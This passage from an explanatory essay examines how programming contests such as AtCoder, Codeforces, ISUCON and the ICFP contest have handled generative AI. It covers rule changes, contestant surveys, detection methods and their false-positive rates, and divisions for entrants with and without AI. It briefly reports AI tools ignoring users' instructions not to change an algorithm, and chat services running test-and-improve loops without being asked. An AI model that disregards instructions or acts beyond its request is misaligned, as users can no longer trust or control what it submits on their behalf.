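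maroonrk had in fact tested the problems on GPT-5 Pro, a paid OpenAI model, until the query limit ran out, and it had failed. The wording of problem C had changed along the way, so the final version got only two tests, though maroonrk doubted that this was the root cause. Two failures are weak evidence in any case. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five. Two independent tests will then both fail with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and a setter would need 14 tests to cut the chance of missing the danger to below 5%. If 50 contestants each ask the same model once, about ten of them will get a solution. One participant in the discussion of maroonrk's announcement proposed accepting any problem that GPT-5 Pro fails in four separate attempts. On the same assumption, this test would still let the problem through 41% of the time.

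The contest stayed rated, and its results counted toward places in the 2026 algorithm final. maroonrk thought cancelling the results would amount to punishing people under a rule made afterwards. AtCoder banned AI from future Grand Contests and planned to hold more of them, so that this one would matter less.

Less than a week later, AtCoder brought all three series under one rule and removed two of the three exceptions. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025) gives the reasons. AtCoder could not clearly define which code completion suggestions went too far, and contestants could not prevent a very sophisticated one from appearing. A contestant who types a function's name and sees a complete algorithm has received the idea, even if they reject the suggestion. AtCoder removed the exception for language conversion for a similar reason.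 It had required contestants to tell the AI not to alter the algorithm, but users reported that AI sometimes ignored their instructions. A contestant could therefore give the required instruction and still submit a forbidden program.

In July 2025, AtCoder still let contestants read the AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. From October, it told them to avoid such summaries and not to use conversational search at all (AtCoder, 2025). A summary that appears by accident is not automatically a violation, but deliberately using one can lead to suspension. Contestants may still use code that an AI wrote before the contest began. They may therefore use a prepared implementation of Dijkstra's algorithm, whatever its source, but may not ask an AI for the same code during the contest.

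### Heuristic contests and automated loops

For heuristic contests, by contrast, AtCoder's rule of June 2025 let contestants use AI to suggest strategies, provide explanations, fix bugs and write whole programs from a description (AtCoder, 2025). It forbade only automatically generating many candidate programs and selecting among them by score. A contestant could not, for example, use a script to send the same request 100 times and keep the best answer, but could resend a request by hand when the first answer had a bug. Contestants could still tune a program's numerical settings automatically if they did so without generative AI, because a person had designed the strategy being tuned.

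AtCoder set this limit because a person has time for only a few experiments in a short contest, while a script can run hundreds. Allowing such scripts would make results depend on who could afford the computation. AtCoder called the rule a preventive measure in its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025), and believed that hardly anyone had yet used AI in the forbidden way. Sakana AI later spent $1,300 on winning one short contest, which suggests that the concern about money was reasonable.

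The weak point was a clause that let contestants use an AI agent such as Claude Code unless it internally ran test cases and generated or selected several candidates. Whether a contestant had followed the rule therefore depended on what the software did out of sight. This was workable while improvement loops took some effort to build, because anyone who had written a script to run one would almost certainly know they were using it.

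By July 2026 a contestant could break the rule without building anything, just by asking one question in a chat window. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that some ordinary chat services, given a standard prompt, would improve a program, run it on test cases and improve it again without further instruction. AtCoder acknowledged that users cannot accurately determine what such services do internally. It first planned to allow the services in long heuristic contests, including their test runs, but withdrew that plan within the month and asked contestants whether they would prefer separate human-only and AI divisions.

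Since 29 August 2026, AtCoder's short heuristic contests have had a human-only format, which forbids AI apart from named exceptions. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) allows contestants to use set prompts to translate the problem and to convert the supplied tools into another programming language. They may also use the completion features of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains AI Assistant. All other uses of AI are forbidden, including asking a chatbot to explain the problem or comment on a score.

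AtCoder considered it impractical to design short contests around AI instead. According to its *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), problems difficult enough for people with AI might overburden those without it. On conventional problems, contestants using the more expensive AI plans already had little room to contribute their own ideas.

AtCoder bans completion tools in algorithm contests but permits them in heuristic contests because contestants spend their time on different things. A solution to an algorithm problem is often short and built around one idea. A comment describing a function can act as a prompt, so a completion tool may supply much of the answer. A heuristic program tends to be much longer, and AtCoder judged that writing all of it unaided would be too heavy a burden. Its quality also depends on repeated experiments, and a completion tool that responds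 at once to the code on the screen does not run the program, study the score or plan the next change.

Comments can act as prompts in heuristic contests too, so allowing completion there is a compromise and doesn't prove that it is harmless. AtCoder's judgement covers only current tools. It expects that programmers will seldom write large amounts of code without AI in future, and it does not want to remove permitted features every time AI improves. For the longer term, it is considering an official AI service for all contestants.

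### What contestants and organisers accept

A rule that relies on honesty works better if participants agree with it. In a study that appeared at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, Pan and colleagues asked contestants and organisers which uses of AI they would allow. They recruited 37 interviewees between May and August 2025 through forums, social media and personal recommendations. The interviewees included contestants from novices to world champions, problem setters, coaches and the stewards who run or police contest sites, though none of the official stewards came from Codeforces. They also surveyed 207 people, 92% of them male, and the researchers describe their sample as skewed toward East Asia. These opinions date from mid-2025, before Grand Contest 073 and the AI victories of 2026.

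In the survey, 89% agreed that using AI during an official contest is essentially cheating, and 76% wanted to require contestants to disclose any AI use afterwards. Respondents were divided over minor help such as code completion, which about 40% supported and about 37% opposed. With 207 respondents, the standard error of that three-point difference is about six points, which is too large to tell which side is larger. The split was about the same on a tiered system, in which beginners' contests would exclude AI and advanced ones would allow some.

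The wording also makes these figures hard to interpret. Most platforms already banned AI help with solutions, so someone could call it cheating because it broke the rules, without believing the rules were right. 88% said they would comply with whatever organisers decided. The question on minor help asked whether it was acceptable to allow "only minor AI help" but not full solutions. People who wanted no AI and people who wanted no restrictions would both have to disagree. The tiered question has the same problem because it combines a ban for beginners with permission for experts.

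In their interviews, Pan and colleagues described five uses of AI and asked whether organisers should allow each one, forbid it or decide according to the circumstances. The table compares the answers with two of the rules described above.

| Use during a contest | Interviewees | Codeforces | AtCoder algorithm contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the problem | Nearly all accepted it | Allowed | Allowed with a set prompt |
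| Code completion | Most accepted it | Allowed for minor suggestions | Forbidden |
| Generating template code | Most rejected it | Allowed if simple | Forbidden |
| Checking a program before submitting it | All rejected it | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Asking for conceptual hints | Most rejected it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Template code is standard code that contestants reuse across problems. A few interviewees saw no difference between generating it with AI and using a library. Some who objected to generating it during a contest accepted doing so beforehand, which AtCoder also allows. Most interviewees saw code completion as a continuation of what editors have long done, although some warned that advanced editors now suggest logic as well as syntax.

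The unanimous objection to using AI to check a program before submission makes sense in contests that penalize rejected programs, because contestants must decide when they have tested enough. An AI that finds the fault first removes both the penalty and the need for that decision. However, the explicit ban in the Codeforces rule covers errors that the judge has already reported. An earlier check is forbidden only if it counts as replacing the contestant's reasoning.

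The few who disagreed with the majority about hints included some elite contestants, who would accept one on the hardest problem of a set. One steward also saw no harm in mere discussion with an AI, but was the only interviewee to favour legal action against cheaters. Stewards said they could not reliably detect any of the five uses during a live contest, so these disagreements have limited practical effect online. Only about 61% of survey respondents trusted organisers to enforce AI rules fairly and effectively.

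### What makes a permitted use checkable

Contestants can check their own conduct most easily when a rule refers to what they do, such as pasting in a problem, rather than why they do it. AtCoder's former permission to use code completion "only for increasing coding speed" depended on purpose, as does the Codeforces limit on minor suggestions. In the discussion of Grand Contest 073, a contestant whose result Codeforces had annulled in another round said that Copilot had written most of the routine code and part of a program for trying small cases. The contestant denied asking an AI for the solution but called the amount of help borderline and did not plan to appeal. A list of permitted products avoids this uncertainty only while the products keep doing the same things, and some chat services began to run improvement loops without changing their names.

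Organisers can check a permitted use of AI only if it leaves a trace. AtCoder's November 2024 rule on language conversion came closest to ensuring this. It required contestants to include their original program as comments at the top of the converted one, so anyone could check whether the algorithm had changed (AtCoder, 2024). This could expose a conversion that changed the algorithm, but not a contestant who had asked an AI to write both versions. A set translation prompt offers weaker evidence, because contestants could save the conversation and show it on request but could not prove that they had no other window open. One Codeforces participant suggested that the site provide translation tools itself, which would give contestants one less reason to open a chatbot during a round.

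A complete ban makes evidence of AI use easier to interpret. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* excludes even Copilot's code completion from a computer-security contest, so any trace of AI use shows a violation and nobody has to argue about how much the tool contributed, though the organisers still have to find the trace. COMAP (2025), which runs contests in mathematical modelling, instead lets teams use AI if they disclose all of it, including code completion. Judges can compare the disclosure with the work, and an omission is itself an offence. But contestants have less reason to disclose accurately the more they have to hide.

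Interviewees in the study by Pan and colleagues suggested that a platform could get better evidence by supplying the editor in which everyone writes code, with the same settings and a basic record of activity. It could then switch on only the permitted features. One steward objected that such software would be expensive to maintain, would break on some systems and would start an arms race with cheats. It would also put contestants with slow machines or restrictive networks at a disadvantage, and it could not detect a chatbot on a second device.

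A contestant proposed an audit lottery, in which randomly selected entrants would have to explain their accepted programs after each round. They could support their explanations with notes made during the contest and fixed by a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. If a platform audited 2% of entrants in each contest, someone who competed 25 times a year would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of facing at least one audit. Someone who opened a new account for each contest would risk only that account each time. An audit would also test whether entrants understand their programs, not whether they wrote them, so a strong programmer who had carefully studied an AI's solution could pass.

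## Detecting AI help that the rules forbid

Nobody watches contestants' screens in an online round, so organisers have to infer AI use from the submitted programs, the submission times and each contestant's earlier results. Um_nik, who has coordinated a Codeforces round, wrote that nothing can completely prevent cheating in online competitions, with or without AI. Organisers can catch some of it, but their methods also flag some honest contestants.

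### Matching programs

The oldest method is to look for programs that resemble each other. Moss, a tool that Alex Aiken developed in 1994 and many universities still use, cuts programs into short overlapping sequences, turns a selection of these into numerical fingerprints, and lists the pairs of programs that share the most fingerprints. Renaming variables does not hide a copy from Moss. Under its AI rule of September 2024, Codeforces treats a match between two contestants' programs as evidence of cheating unless the shared code was public before the round.

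A match is strong evidence only when honest contestants would have written different programs, and on short tasks they often write nearly the same one. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites an analysis of exercises with solutions of about ten lines. On some of these exercises, Moss flagged 93% of submissions as similar, although nothing else suggested cheating.

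When contestants use AI, missed cheating is the more common error, because they don't need to copy one another's programs. Two people who ask the same model may still receive nearly the same program, but Dickey also cites experiments in which ChatGPT's programs often resembled students' programs less than the students' programs resembled one another. Matches should become rarer as models can solve a problem in more ways. One coordinator of beginners' contests told Pan and colleagues about users who had relied on AI in thirty contests without being flagged automatically.

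The same thing has happened in teaching. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) report in *Argus* that Moss found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment in a C programming course at Purdue University in spring 2026, far fewer than in earlier years. The staff concluded from other evidence that nearly half the class had used AI.

### Code that looks machine-written

A style classifier judges each program on its own, so it does not need a second copy. Some classifiers require no training examples and simply assume that a language model will find AI-written code more predictable than human code. Others learn from programs of known origin. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained two copies of a small language model, one on human-written files and one on AI-written files. Their detector reads a program one token (a word, symbol or fragment) at a time and computes

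s = log p(AI) − log p(human)

where p(AI) and p(human) are the probabilities that the two copies gave to that token. If the AI-trained copy gave it 0.6 and the human-trained copy 0.3, s is log 2, or about 0.69, which counts towards AI authorship. The basic version averages s over the whole file, so a few AI-written lines in a long human file hardly change the result. A refined version also judges blocks of lines separately.

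Xu and colleagues tested detectors on files that recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, had written or altered. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of human-written files. The six untrained detectors caught less than 1% of the AI files, no better than picking files at random. The best existing trained detector caught 36%, and a new one caught 48%. Trained detectors did much worse on files in which AI had only completed or filled in a person's code. Codeforces and AtCoder also forbid contestants from taking just the idea from an AI and typing the program unaided, but doing so leaves no AI-written text to detect.

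Detectors also do much worse on code unlike the code they were trained on. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) assembled two million programs by people and by 77 models, and trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detectors averaged 0.63 on more code of the same kind, 0.42 on solutions to algorithm problems in other programming languages, and about 0.20 on other kinds of software.

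A detector can work on code from models it wasn't trained on. The one that Xu and colleagues built did about as well on four such models. On a different research group's collection, however, one version caught only 14.5% of AI files at the same false-alarm rate. After retraining on that collection, it caught 94%. A detector trained on a contest site's own archive might therefore work well there, as long as contestants keep using AI in the ways the archive records. Models are also getting better at writing in whatever style a user requests, which leaves fewer stylistic differences for a classifier to detect.

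Some honest programmers are more likely than others to trigger false alarms. On 19,445 files from before 2022, when few people had AI assistants, the new detector's false alarm rate was between 0.55% and 0.81%, but the rate for the worst-affected programming language was about ten times the overall rate. Orel and colleagues found some human programs that every detector they tested misclassified as AI output. When they read these programs, they saw no typical signs of AI, only code unlike the human examples in the training data. If organisers use a second detector to confirm the first, it may therefore wrongly flag the same unusual code.

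### Timing and working history

Timing can reveal a performance that does not fit a contestant's record. Codeforces user vn4k (2026) proposed in *Enough Is Enough* combining a style score with solve times, so that a beginner who solved a hard problem in three minutes would look suspicious. But such a contestant may have seen the problem before or may be an expert with a new account. Submission times also show only when contestants sent their programs, not when they obtained them, so someone using an AI that can solve most of a round within minutes can choose when to submit each solution.

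A record of unfinished work is more informative. In the Purdue course, students compiled their programs on a university server that saved every version. Argus, which Racovan and colleagues built, gives points for C features that the course had not taught, for finishing unusually fast, and for large blocks of code that appear all at once. It then ranks students for human review. Three staff members independently examined the students with the most points, met to agree on each case, and gave students the benefit of the doubt. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first exam, or 45.7%.

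Racovan and colleagues checked the flags against the course's supervised written exams, on which flagged students averaged 61.9% and the others 73.5%. The correlation between Argus scores and exam marks was near zero in 2022 and 2023 and had reached −0.54 by 2026. This is good evidence that Argus picks out a group that differs from the rest, but it can't confirm any one accusation. Students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often. Also, those with only one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, not far below the unflagged students.

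Students can also score high for innocent reasons. Some had programmed before and knew features that the course had not covered, and others pasted code from the assignment. For four of the 150 highest scorers, the reviewers found too little evidence to pursue a case. The review took about 24 hours of staff time. Most contest sites could not repeat it, because they receive only what contestants submit.

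### Supervised results and questions to the author

Pan and colleagues suggest comparing online ratings with results from supervised events, as chess investigators compare the quality of a player's moves with their rating. A site might review anyone whose online rating jumps by more than 500 points while their supervised results stay low. Under the rating formula, a player's expected score against someone rated 500 points higher is only 1/(1 + 10^1.25), or about 0.05, so a gap that large is hard to explain by an ordinary bad day.

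Better models do not hide the gap between online and supervised results, and may widen it by giving more help online. But most online contestants never attend a supervised event, and those who do may have only one result, which nerves or an unfamiliar keyboard can spoil. An ICPC result belongs to a team of three, so it does not isolate one member's ability. Online ratings are also relative, so if many people use AI, honest contestants lose places and their ratings fall even if their skill has not changed.

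Organisers can also ask contestants about their programs. In Dickey's competitive programming course at Purdue, staff asked students to explain their solutions, say where they got stuck, describe how they fixed their bugs and rewrite key parts. Dickey found this effective but too laborious for very large classes. Someone who cannot explain a program probably did not write it. As with the audit lottery, a good explanation is weaker evidence that they did, and it will become weaker still as AI gets better at teaching people how its programs work.

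### What the Codeforces logs show

Pan and colleagues collected the logs of all 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025 that met their criteria, covering 4.84 million participations and 64.3 million submissions. They counted the contestants Codeforces had removed from the standings after invalidating at least one submission. Codeforces sorts contestants into divisions by rating, with the strongest in Division 1. It removed about 2–3% of participants in Divisions 3 and 4, 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1.

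These rates did not jump after the AI rule of September 2024, and in Divisions 2 and 3 they fell slightly. The rule may have deterred people, or Codeforces may have missed most of the AI use. The logs are not enough to tell, because they record only what the site caught and do not separate AI use from ordinary copying. The rate in Division 1 may be low because strong contestants cheat less or because they are harder to catch.

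Pan and colleagues therefore added two indirect measures, and both rose after the rule. One was the share of accepted programs written in Python, which might grow if people submitted more AI-written code. But Python has also become more common in teaching, and AI can write C++ just as readily. The researchers call this measure coarse and noisy.

The other measure was how evenly contestants spaced their solutions. For everyone with at least three accepted programs, Pan and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the gaps between solves by the average gap. The result is zero when all the gaps are equal. For example, solves at minutes 10, 40 and 72 have gaps of 30 and 32 minutes, which gives a result of about 0.03. They found tens of thousands of cases below 0.05 and took this as a sign of scripts or other automated help.

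Chance could account for many of these cases. Someone with three solves has only two gaps between them. If the second solve falls at a random moment between the first and the third, the value will be below 0.05 about one time in twenty. With millions of participations, that could produce tens of thousands of evenly spaced results without any automation. The paper also reports the rise in such cases as a count, not a share, so larger rounds, or more people solving at least three problems, would also raise the number. Pan and colleagues treat the measure as a conservative lower bound on automation, but it cannot be one if so many cases may be due to chance.

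After Codeforces removed some entrants from its Goodbye 2025 round, one contestant's rank improved from 3141 to 3017. In *Goodbye 2025*, the participant ink65536 (2026) concluded from this 124-place change that about 4% of the top 3,000 had used AI. This single change gives a rough idea of how many people the site removed near the top, but not of why it removed them or how many others it missed.

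### How many accusations would be wrong

When few people cheat, a large share of the people flagged by even an accurate detector can be innocent. Suppose a round has 20,000 entrants and 2% of them, or 400, use AI. A detector that catches 60% of them correctly flags 240. If it also flags 0.5% of the 19,600 honest entrants, that adds 98 false accusations, so 29% of the 338 people flagged are innocent. The table shows how this percentage changes with the amount of cheating for the same detector.

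| Entrants using AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 24 | 100 | 81% |
| 2% | 240 | 98 | 29% |
| 20% | 2,400 | 80 | 3% |

A flag is therefore much weaker evidence in a field where cheating is rare than in a class like the one at Purdue. The best detector that Xu and colleagues measured is also worse than the one in this example. With its rates of 48% caught and 1% false alarms, the same round would produce about 194 correct flags and 196 wrong ones. An honest contestant's risk of being falsely flagged at least once also grows with each round entered. At 0.5% a round, it reaches about 12% after 25 rounds (1 − 0.995²⁵), and it is much higher for someone with an unusual style.

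Human reviewers can clear many innocent people if they look at new evidence, such as a contestant's earlier programs. Spending ten minutes on each of the 338 people would take about 56 hours for a single round.

Stewards told Pan and colleagues that false positives were almost nonexistent. The supporting figures come from ten contests on one steward's platform, not from Codeforces. The platform labelled under 2% of entrants as cheaters and reversed only a handful of its thousands of sanctions. Pan and colleagues estimate a normal participant's risk of being wrongly labelled a cheater at well below 0.01%.

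But reversals reveal only the mistakes that someone contests and the platform then admits. The study reports that appeals are rare and that those in AI cases seldom succeed. If one in ten of the 98 innocent people in the example appealed, and one in ten of those appeals succeeded, the platform would record about one reversal. Its records would look nearly perfect even though more than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

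A wrong label can go unrecorded if the contestant doesn't appeal. One of the study's interviewees, whom a volunteer-run system had labelled an AI user, denied using AI but admitted taking ideas from classmates in the same room. The contestant opened a new account instead of appealing. If the contestant was telling the truth, they had cheated, but the label was still wrong. Volunteers who run a public database of suspected cheats also had to withdraw a cluster of labels after finding that a coding habit they had taken as a sign of AI had misled them.

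A better test would run the whole procedure, including human review, on programs written before AI assistants existed, so that any AI flag would be false. Xu and colleagues tested their detector this way, and Racovan and colleagues found that Argus gave very low scores to student work from 2020 and 2022. To support a claimed error rate of 0.01%, a platform would need to test about 30,000 such programs without a false flag. Even that result might understate the error rate on newer programs, because people who learn from AI-written code may begin to write like it.

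### Supervised venues

Organisers can avoid most of these problems by holding the contest on site and on their own machines, as the ICPC and IOI do, but this requires far more than a website. The European Junior Olympiad in Informatics, for example, holds two four-hour contest days and a two-hour practice session so that contestants can get used to the workstations. Its *Contest Rules* (2026) also include a section on quarantine.

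The larger loss is that fewer people could compete. The contests in Pan and colleagues' logs averaged about 14,400 participants, whereas the 2026 IOI had nearly 400. With one supervisor for every 30 people, an average two-hour Codeforces round would need 480 supervisors, or 960 hours of supervision, as well as rooms, computers and travel. Many contestants live too far from a suitable venue to attend every week, or at all.

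Supervising contestants may not be enough if the organisers don't control the machines. The University of Waterloo runs the Canadian Computing Competition, a school contest that can help students who apply there. According to The Logic (2025), the organisers withheld the official 2025 results because many students had submitted code they had not written. An AI suggestion can look much like ordinary typing to someone walking past, and the Wikipedia article *Canadian Computing Competition* says that supervisors found it difficult to recognise assistants built into coding software.

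CEMC's *2025 Canadian Computing Olympiad Summary* (2025) records that the next stage went ahead on site at Waterloo that May and led to the selection of Canada's IOI team. CEMC, the Waterloo centre that runs both events, had planned further safeguards for the school contest, and it published an honour roll again the following year (CEMC, 2026). An open first round followed by a supervised final keeps some of the reach of an online contest and protects the final ranking, but honest entrants can still lose their places in the final to people who cheated in the first round.

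### Contests that closed

That weakness ended a Canadian mathematics qualifier, the Repêchage, a take-home test that gave students another route towards the national olympiad team. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports that the score needed to advance reached 100% for the first time, and that the organisers discontinued the test over concerns about cheating. At that cutoff, any mistake would eliminate an honest student. Bradford, a high-school student who follows these contests, says that results in supervised tests have hardly changed.

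On 23 November 2026, the organiser of the Atari Homebrew Awards, which honour amateur games for old Atari machines, suspended what would have been the ninth edition. *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games* (Gach, 2026) reports that some developers had begun to release several games a week with AI help. The organiser, who runs the ZeroPage Homebrew show, had no interest in honouring "the output of large language models" but could not find a rule to keep it out, according to *AI kills another coding competition* (Chalk, 2026).

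Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026) describes three options that the organiser considered. A complete ban would have excluded talented programmers who had used AI only for a repetitive chore such as entering data. Admitting everything would have made games that AI produced in days compete with games that people had spent months coding by hand. Limiting the amount of AI would have required the organiser to measure it, and Gach notes that this depends on honest disclosure, because testing software can lead to false accusations. The awards considered every game released during the year without requiring developers to enter, so there was no entry form on which to ask for a declaration.

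## Contests that assume everyone uses AI

An organiser who cannot keep AI out of a contest can let everyone use it and design the contest on the assumption that they will. The organiser then has to decide which tools to allow, how much the tools may do on their own, who pays for them and who competes against whom.

### AtCoder's plan for two divisions

AtCoder's long heuristic contests last a week or more and often require a lot of code, so a complete ban on AI would put off people who program with it every day, but allowing it would put off people who enjoy finding and testing ideas themselves. In a survey that closed on 17 August 2026, AtCoder proposed giving each group its own division. Entrants in the human-only division could use AI for little beyond translation and code completion, although they could still use it for their jobs or studies during the contest. Those in the with-AI division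 could ask it for approaches and have it write and change their code and analyse the results.

Even in the with-AI division, AtCoder would ban tools built to solve its contests and private systems that generate, run, score and improve programs automatically, because people are supposed to solve the problems, not compete at developing AI systems. The ban would cover ALE-Agent, which Sakana AI used to win a short contest. Ordinary chat services that run a similar improvement loop internally are harder to classify. If AtCoder allows them, a subscriber could get help within the rules that would disqualify someone who wrote a short script to do the same thing. AtCoder has promised to settle this explicitly in the rules.

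The day after the survey closed, AtCoder confirmed that it still planned to introduce the divisions. It first had to change its contest system, and said it would announce the timing separately. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have started the divisions or published the survey results.

Both divisions would work on the same problem and share one standings page that marks each entrant's division, but they would have separate ratings. AtCoder (2025) already did something similar with accounts entered for research, listing them in the standings but leaving them out of the rating calculation.

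Ratings are relative, so in a shared pool, people who competed without AI would lose points as their opponents started using it. Separate pools prevent this, but a rating of 2000 in one division is then not equivalent to 2000 in the other.

People could use the shared standings page to compare scores on the same problem, but not to measure how much AI helps, because entrants choose their own division. Those who choose AI may be weaker on their own, or they may be experts with expensive subscriptions. Someone who alternated between divisions would build up both a solo record and one with AI, but on different problems.

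AtCoder does not plan to split its short contests into divisions with and without AI, because a shared problem hard enough for people with AI might overburden everyone else. Sharing a problem is more practical in a long contest, where people without AI have days to write the code. But an AI service that can keep working for days also benefits from the extra time, so the shared problem may still be too hard for people without AI.

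The onsite finals fall between the two in length. AtCoder is considering either banning AI from them or allowing it under much stricter limits than in online contests.

### Other ways to rank people and AI

At its 2026 finals, AtCoder ranked people only against each other, and OpenAI's agent competed in an exhibition match. AtCoder offered the human winner of the heuristic final a 600,000 yen bonus, on top of the first prize of 1,000,000 yen, for also beating the agent, but nobody earned it. Meta's Hacker Cup opened a separate AI track in 2024 for systems that solve problems without human help. Such a track compares AI systems and their developers, so it does not measure how well people work with AI.

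A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference gave separate awards for "full-agent" and "agent-assisted" entries. Teams submitted GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. A University of Washington team won one full-agent category, came third in another and came second in an agent-assisted one. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that no human wrote or edited any kernel code in the three entries. Organisers therefore can't separate such categories by who wrote the code. They would have to define how much human direction makes an entry "assisted", and then find out how much each team gave.

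VerifyThis, an onsite contest in proving that programs are correct, ranks participants with and without AI together. VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* (2026) lists a prize for the most impressive use of AI alongside those for the best overall, student and one-person teams. A prize is much simpler to run than a second division, but it doesn't help people without AI, who still have to compete against those using it.

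### The ICFP Programming Contest of July 2026

The ICFP Programming Contest is a 72-hour contest that accompanies an academic conference on functional programming. Teams can use any tools they like. In 2025 Team Unagi won with code its members wrote by hand and then improved with ShinkaEvolve, a Sakana AI system that repeatedly modifies and tests programs. This account comes from Takuya Akiba, a team member who works at Sakana AI.

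A year later, the organisers expected some teams to leave the whole contest to an agent. One of them, royalty (2026), wrote in *I'm running a programming contest* that it would not be satisfying if the winning strategy were to run an unmonitored agent in a loop for three days. The organisers still allowed agents, but built the contest around a new programming language called littleman.

A littleman program is a two-dimensional drawing, rather than a sequence of lines as in most programming languages. "Little men" carry out instructions by walking over them, and exchange data through pipes that the programmer draws between them. Programmers therefore have to plan routes and fit everything into the available space as well as find a correct method. The language was new, so no model could have seen many littleman programs in training, and the organisers hoped that its emphasis on spatial reasoning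 would leave people something to do.

Only 40 of about 268 teams solved every problem. One entrant among them relied entirely on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and came 23rd despite spending most of one contest day at a swimming pool. A mostly hand-written entry came 24th. Someone who used no AI, and worked mainly in littleman itself, finished around the middle.

As the organisers had hoped, the agent with the absent owner did not win, but it finished ahead of more than nine in ten teams. The new language made people and models more equal in prior knowledge, but not in learning speed. The organisers had to publish a textbook so that people could use the language, and agents could read it too. These few accounts are not enough to tell how much AI helped, because the person who came 24th may be a much better programmer than the one who finished in the middle.

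### An unattended agent wins ISUCON

The outcome the ICFP organisers had wanted to avoid occurred that autumn in ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a slow web service faster. The contest's benchmark program imitates the service's users and awards points for successful actions. The previous ISUCON was held in December 2024, a few months before Anthropic and OpenAI released their coding agents.

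Many teams practising for ISUCON2026 found that agents could beat the winning scores of past contests in a fairly short time. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the problem setters, writes that they feared the contest would be decided by who spent the most on agents. They discussed banning AI or discouraging its use, but decided to allow everything because they did not think they could enforce a ban and believed that the fastest service should win, however the team had built it.

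The setters then tried to write a problem that would still require human judgement. The service was a photo-sharing network with servers in three simulated regions, and every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. An agent that only read the code could miss this delay, so someone had to examine the running system and decide which data to keep in each region. They also left out a traditional ISUCON fault, in which a program sends a separate database query for every item in a list, because agents now fix it almost instantly.

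kawasy, a former chief technology officer of the Japanese company Wantedly, won ISUCON2026. laiso (2026) reports in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* that kawasy spent more than three months developing a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and keeps it working. kawasy tested the harness on past problems, wrote new ones for practice, and built a tool that used the score history and the time left to determine when to stop. During the contest, the harness ran Claude Code for eight hours without intervention.

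The runner-up, ichyo (2026), in *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, also gave Claude Code a prompt prepared in advance. ichyo used it to have one agent describe what the service did and a second design a fast replacement from that description without seeing the original program. This kept the original's deliberately inefficient design from influencing the new one. ichyo then mostly watched and asked occasional questions that led to further improvements, such as why one of the two Asian servers was idle. Using that server and speeding up the calculation of image signatures helped raise the score from 92,537 to 204,650 in 35 minutes. The final score was 475,546.

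Nobody ran the same agent without ichyo's questions, so we do not know whether it would have found those improvements without them. kawasy's unattended system reached a similar design. Both designs kept the data in memory on every server, had one server put all changes in order, and removed the original database. The setters had expected the best solutions to hold the data in memory within each region, so agents could evidently make the decision that the setters had hoped to leave to people.

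The other teams' accounts show that agents did not make everyone equal. *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* (pirosiki, 2026) is one member's account of a team of two students who decided beforehand not to read or write code. They had prepared tools for the wrong database, but their agent adapted them on the spot. The students spent part of the contest reading the manual and trying out the service. They had practised keeping all data in memory but chose on the day to read most of it from the database, which may have lowered their score considerably. They scored 211,213 and came 36th.

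Another team had noticed that an agent can get stuck on small improvements and miss a large one. *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON* (ikura-hamu, 2026) describes how the team's three members ran separate agents, borrowed ideas from one another's versions and planned to keep the best. They scored about 127,000.

The wide range of scores means ISUCON had no ceiling effect. But the teams differed in their models, preparation, spending and engineering skill, so the ranking cannot show how much each mattered. The ranking measured how well teams had prepared an AI system at least as much as what they did on the day, and AtCoder would ban a system like kawasy's for that reason.

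Counting a person's contributions does not solve the problem either. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks*, darragh (2026) reports coming third out of 3,000 with one teammate in a contest to translate ancient Akkadian tablets on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. darragh wrote no code and sent 10,000 of the 277,000 messages exchanged with the agent, or under 4%. But darragh used those messages to set the workflow and constraints and to check quality, and one of them could have mattered more than thousands of the agent's.

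### How unequal spending distorts a ranking

A more expensive AI plan can provide a better model, longer reasoning and more attempts. A contestant's place can then depend on their subscription, as maroonrk feared after Grand Contest 073. Extra attempts are especially useful in a heuristic contest, because a contestant can score each one and keep the best.

Suppose the scores of an AI's independent attempts are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An entrant who can afford one attempt expects 100 points. The best of ten attempts averages about 115, and the best of a hundred about 125. An entrant whose worse instructions lower the mean to 90 would still expect about 105 from the best of ten, and so would usually beat an entrant with better instructions and only one attempt. In practice, attempts by the same model resemble one another, which reduces the advantage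 of making more attempts. An improvement loop can increase that advantage by using earlier results to guide later attempts. ALE-Agent generated many programs in parallel and analysed the results, at a cost that Sakana AI reports as $1,300.

Averaging scores over more contests reduces the effect of luck but not of spending, because people tend to keep the same subscriptions. Suppose scores in one contest have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from skill, 20 from spending and 40 from chance. Averaged over 50 contests, the variance from chance falls to 40/50 = 0.8, while the variance from skill and spending stays the same. The average scores are then almost perfectly reliable (60/60.8, or about 0.99), but skill accounts for only 66% of their variance (40/60.8) and spending for 33% (20/60.8).

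### Limiting what money can buy

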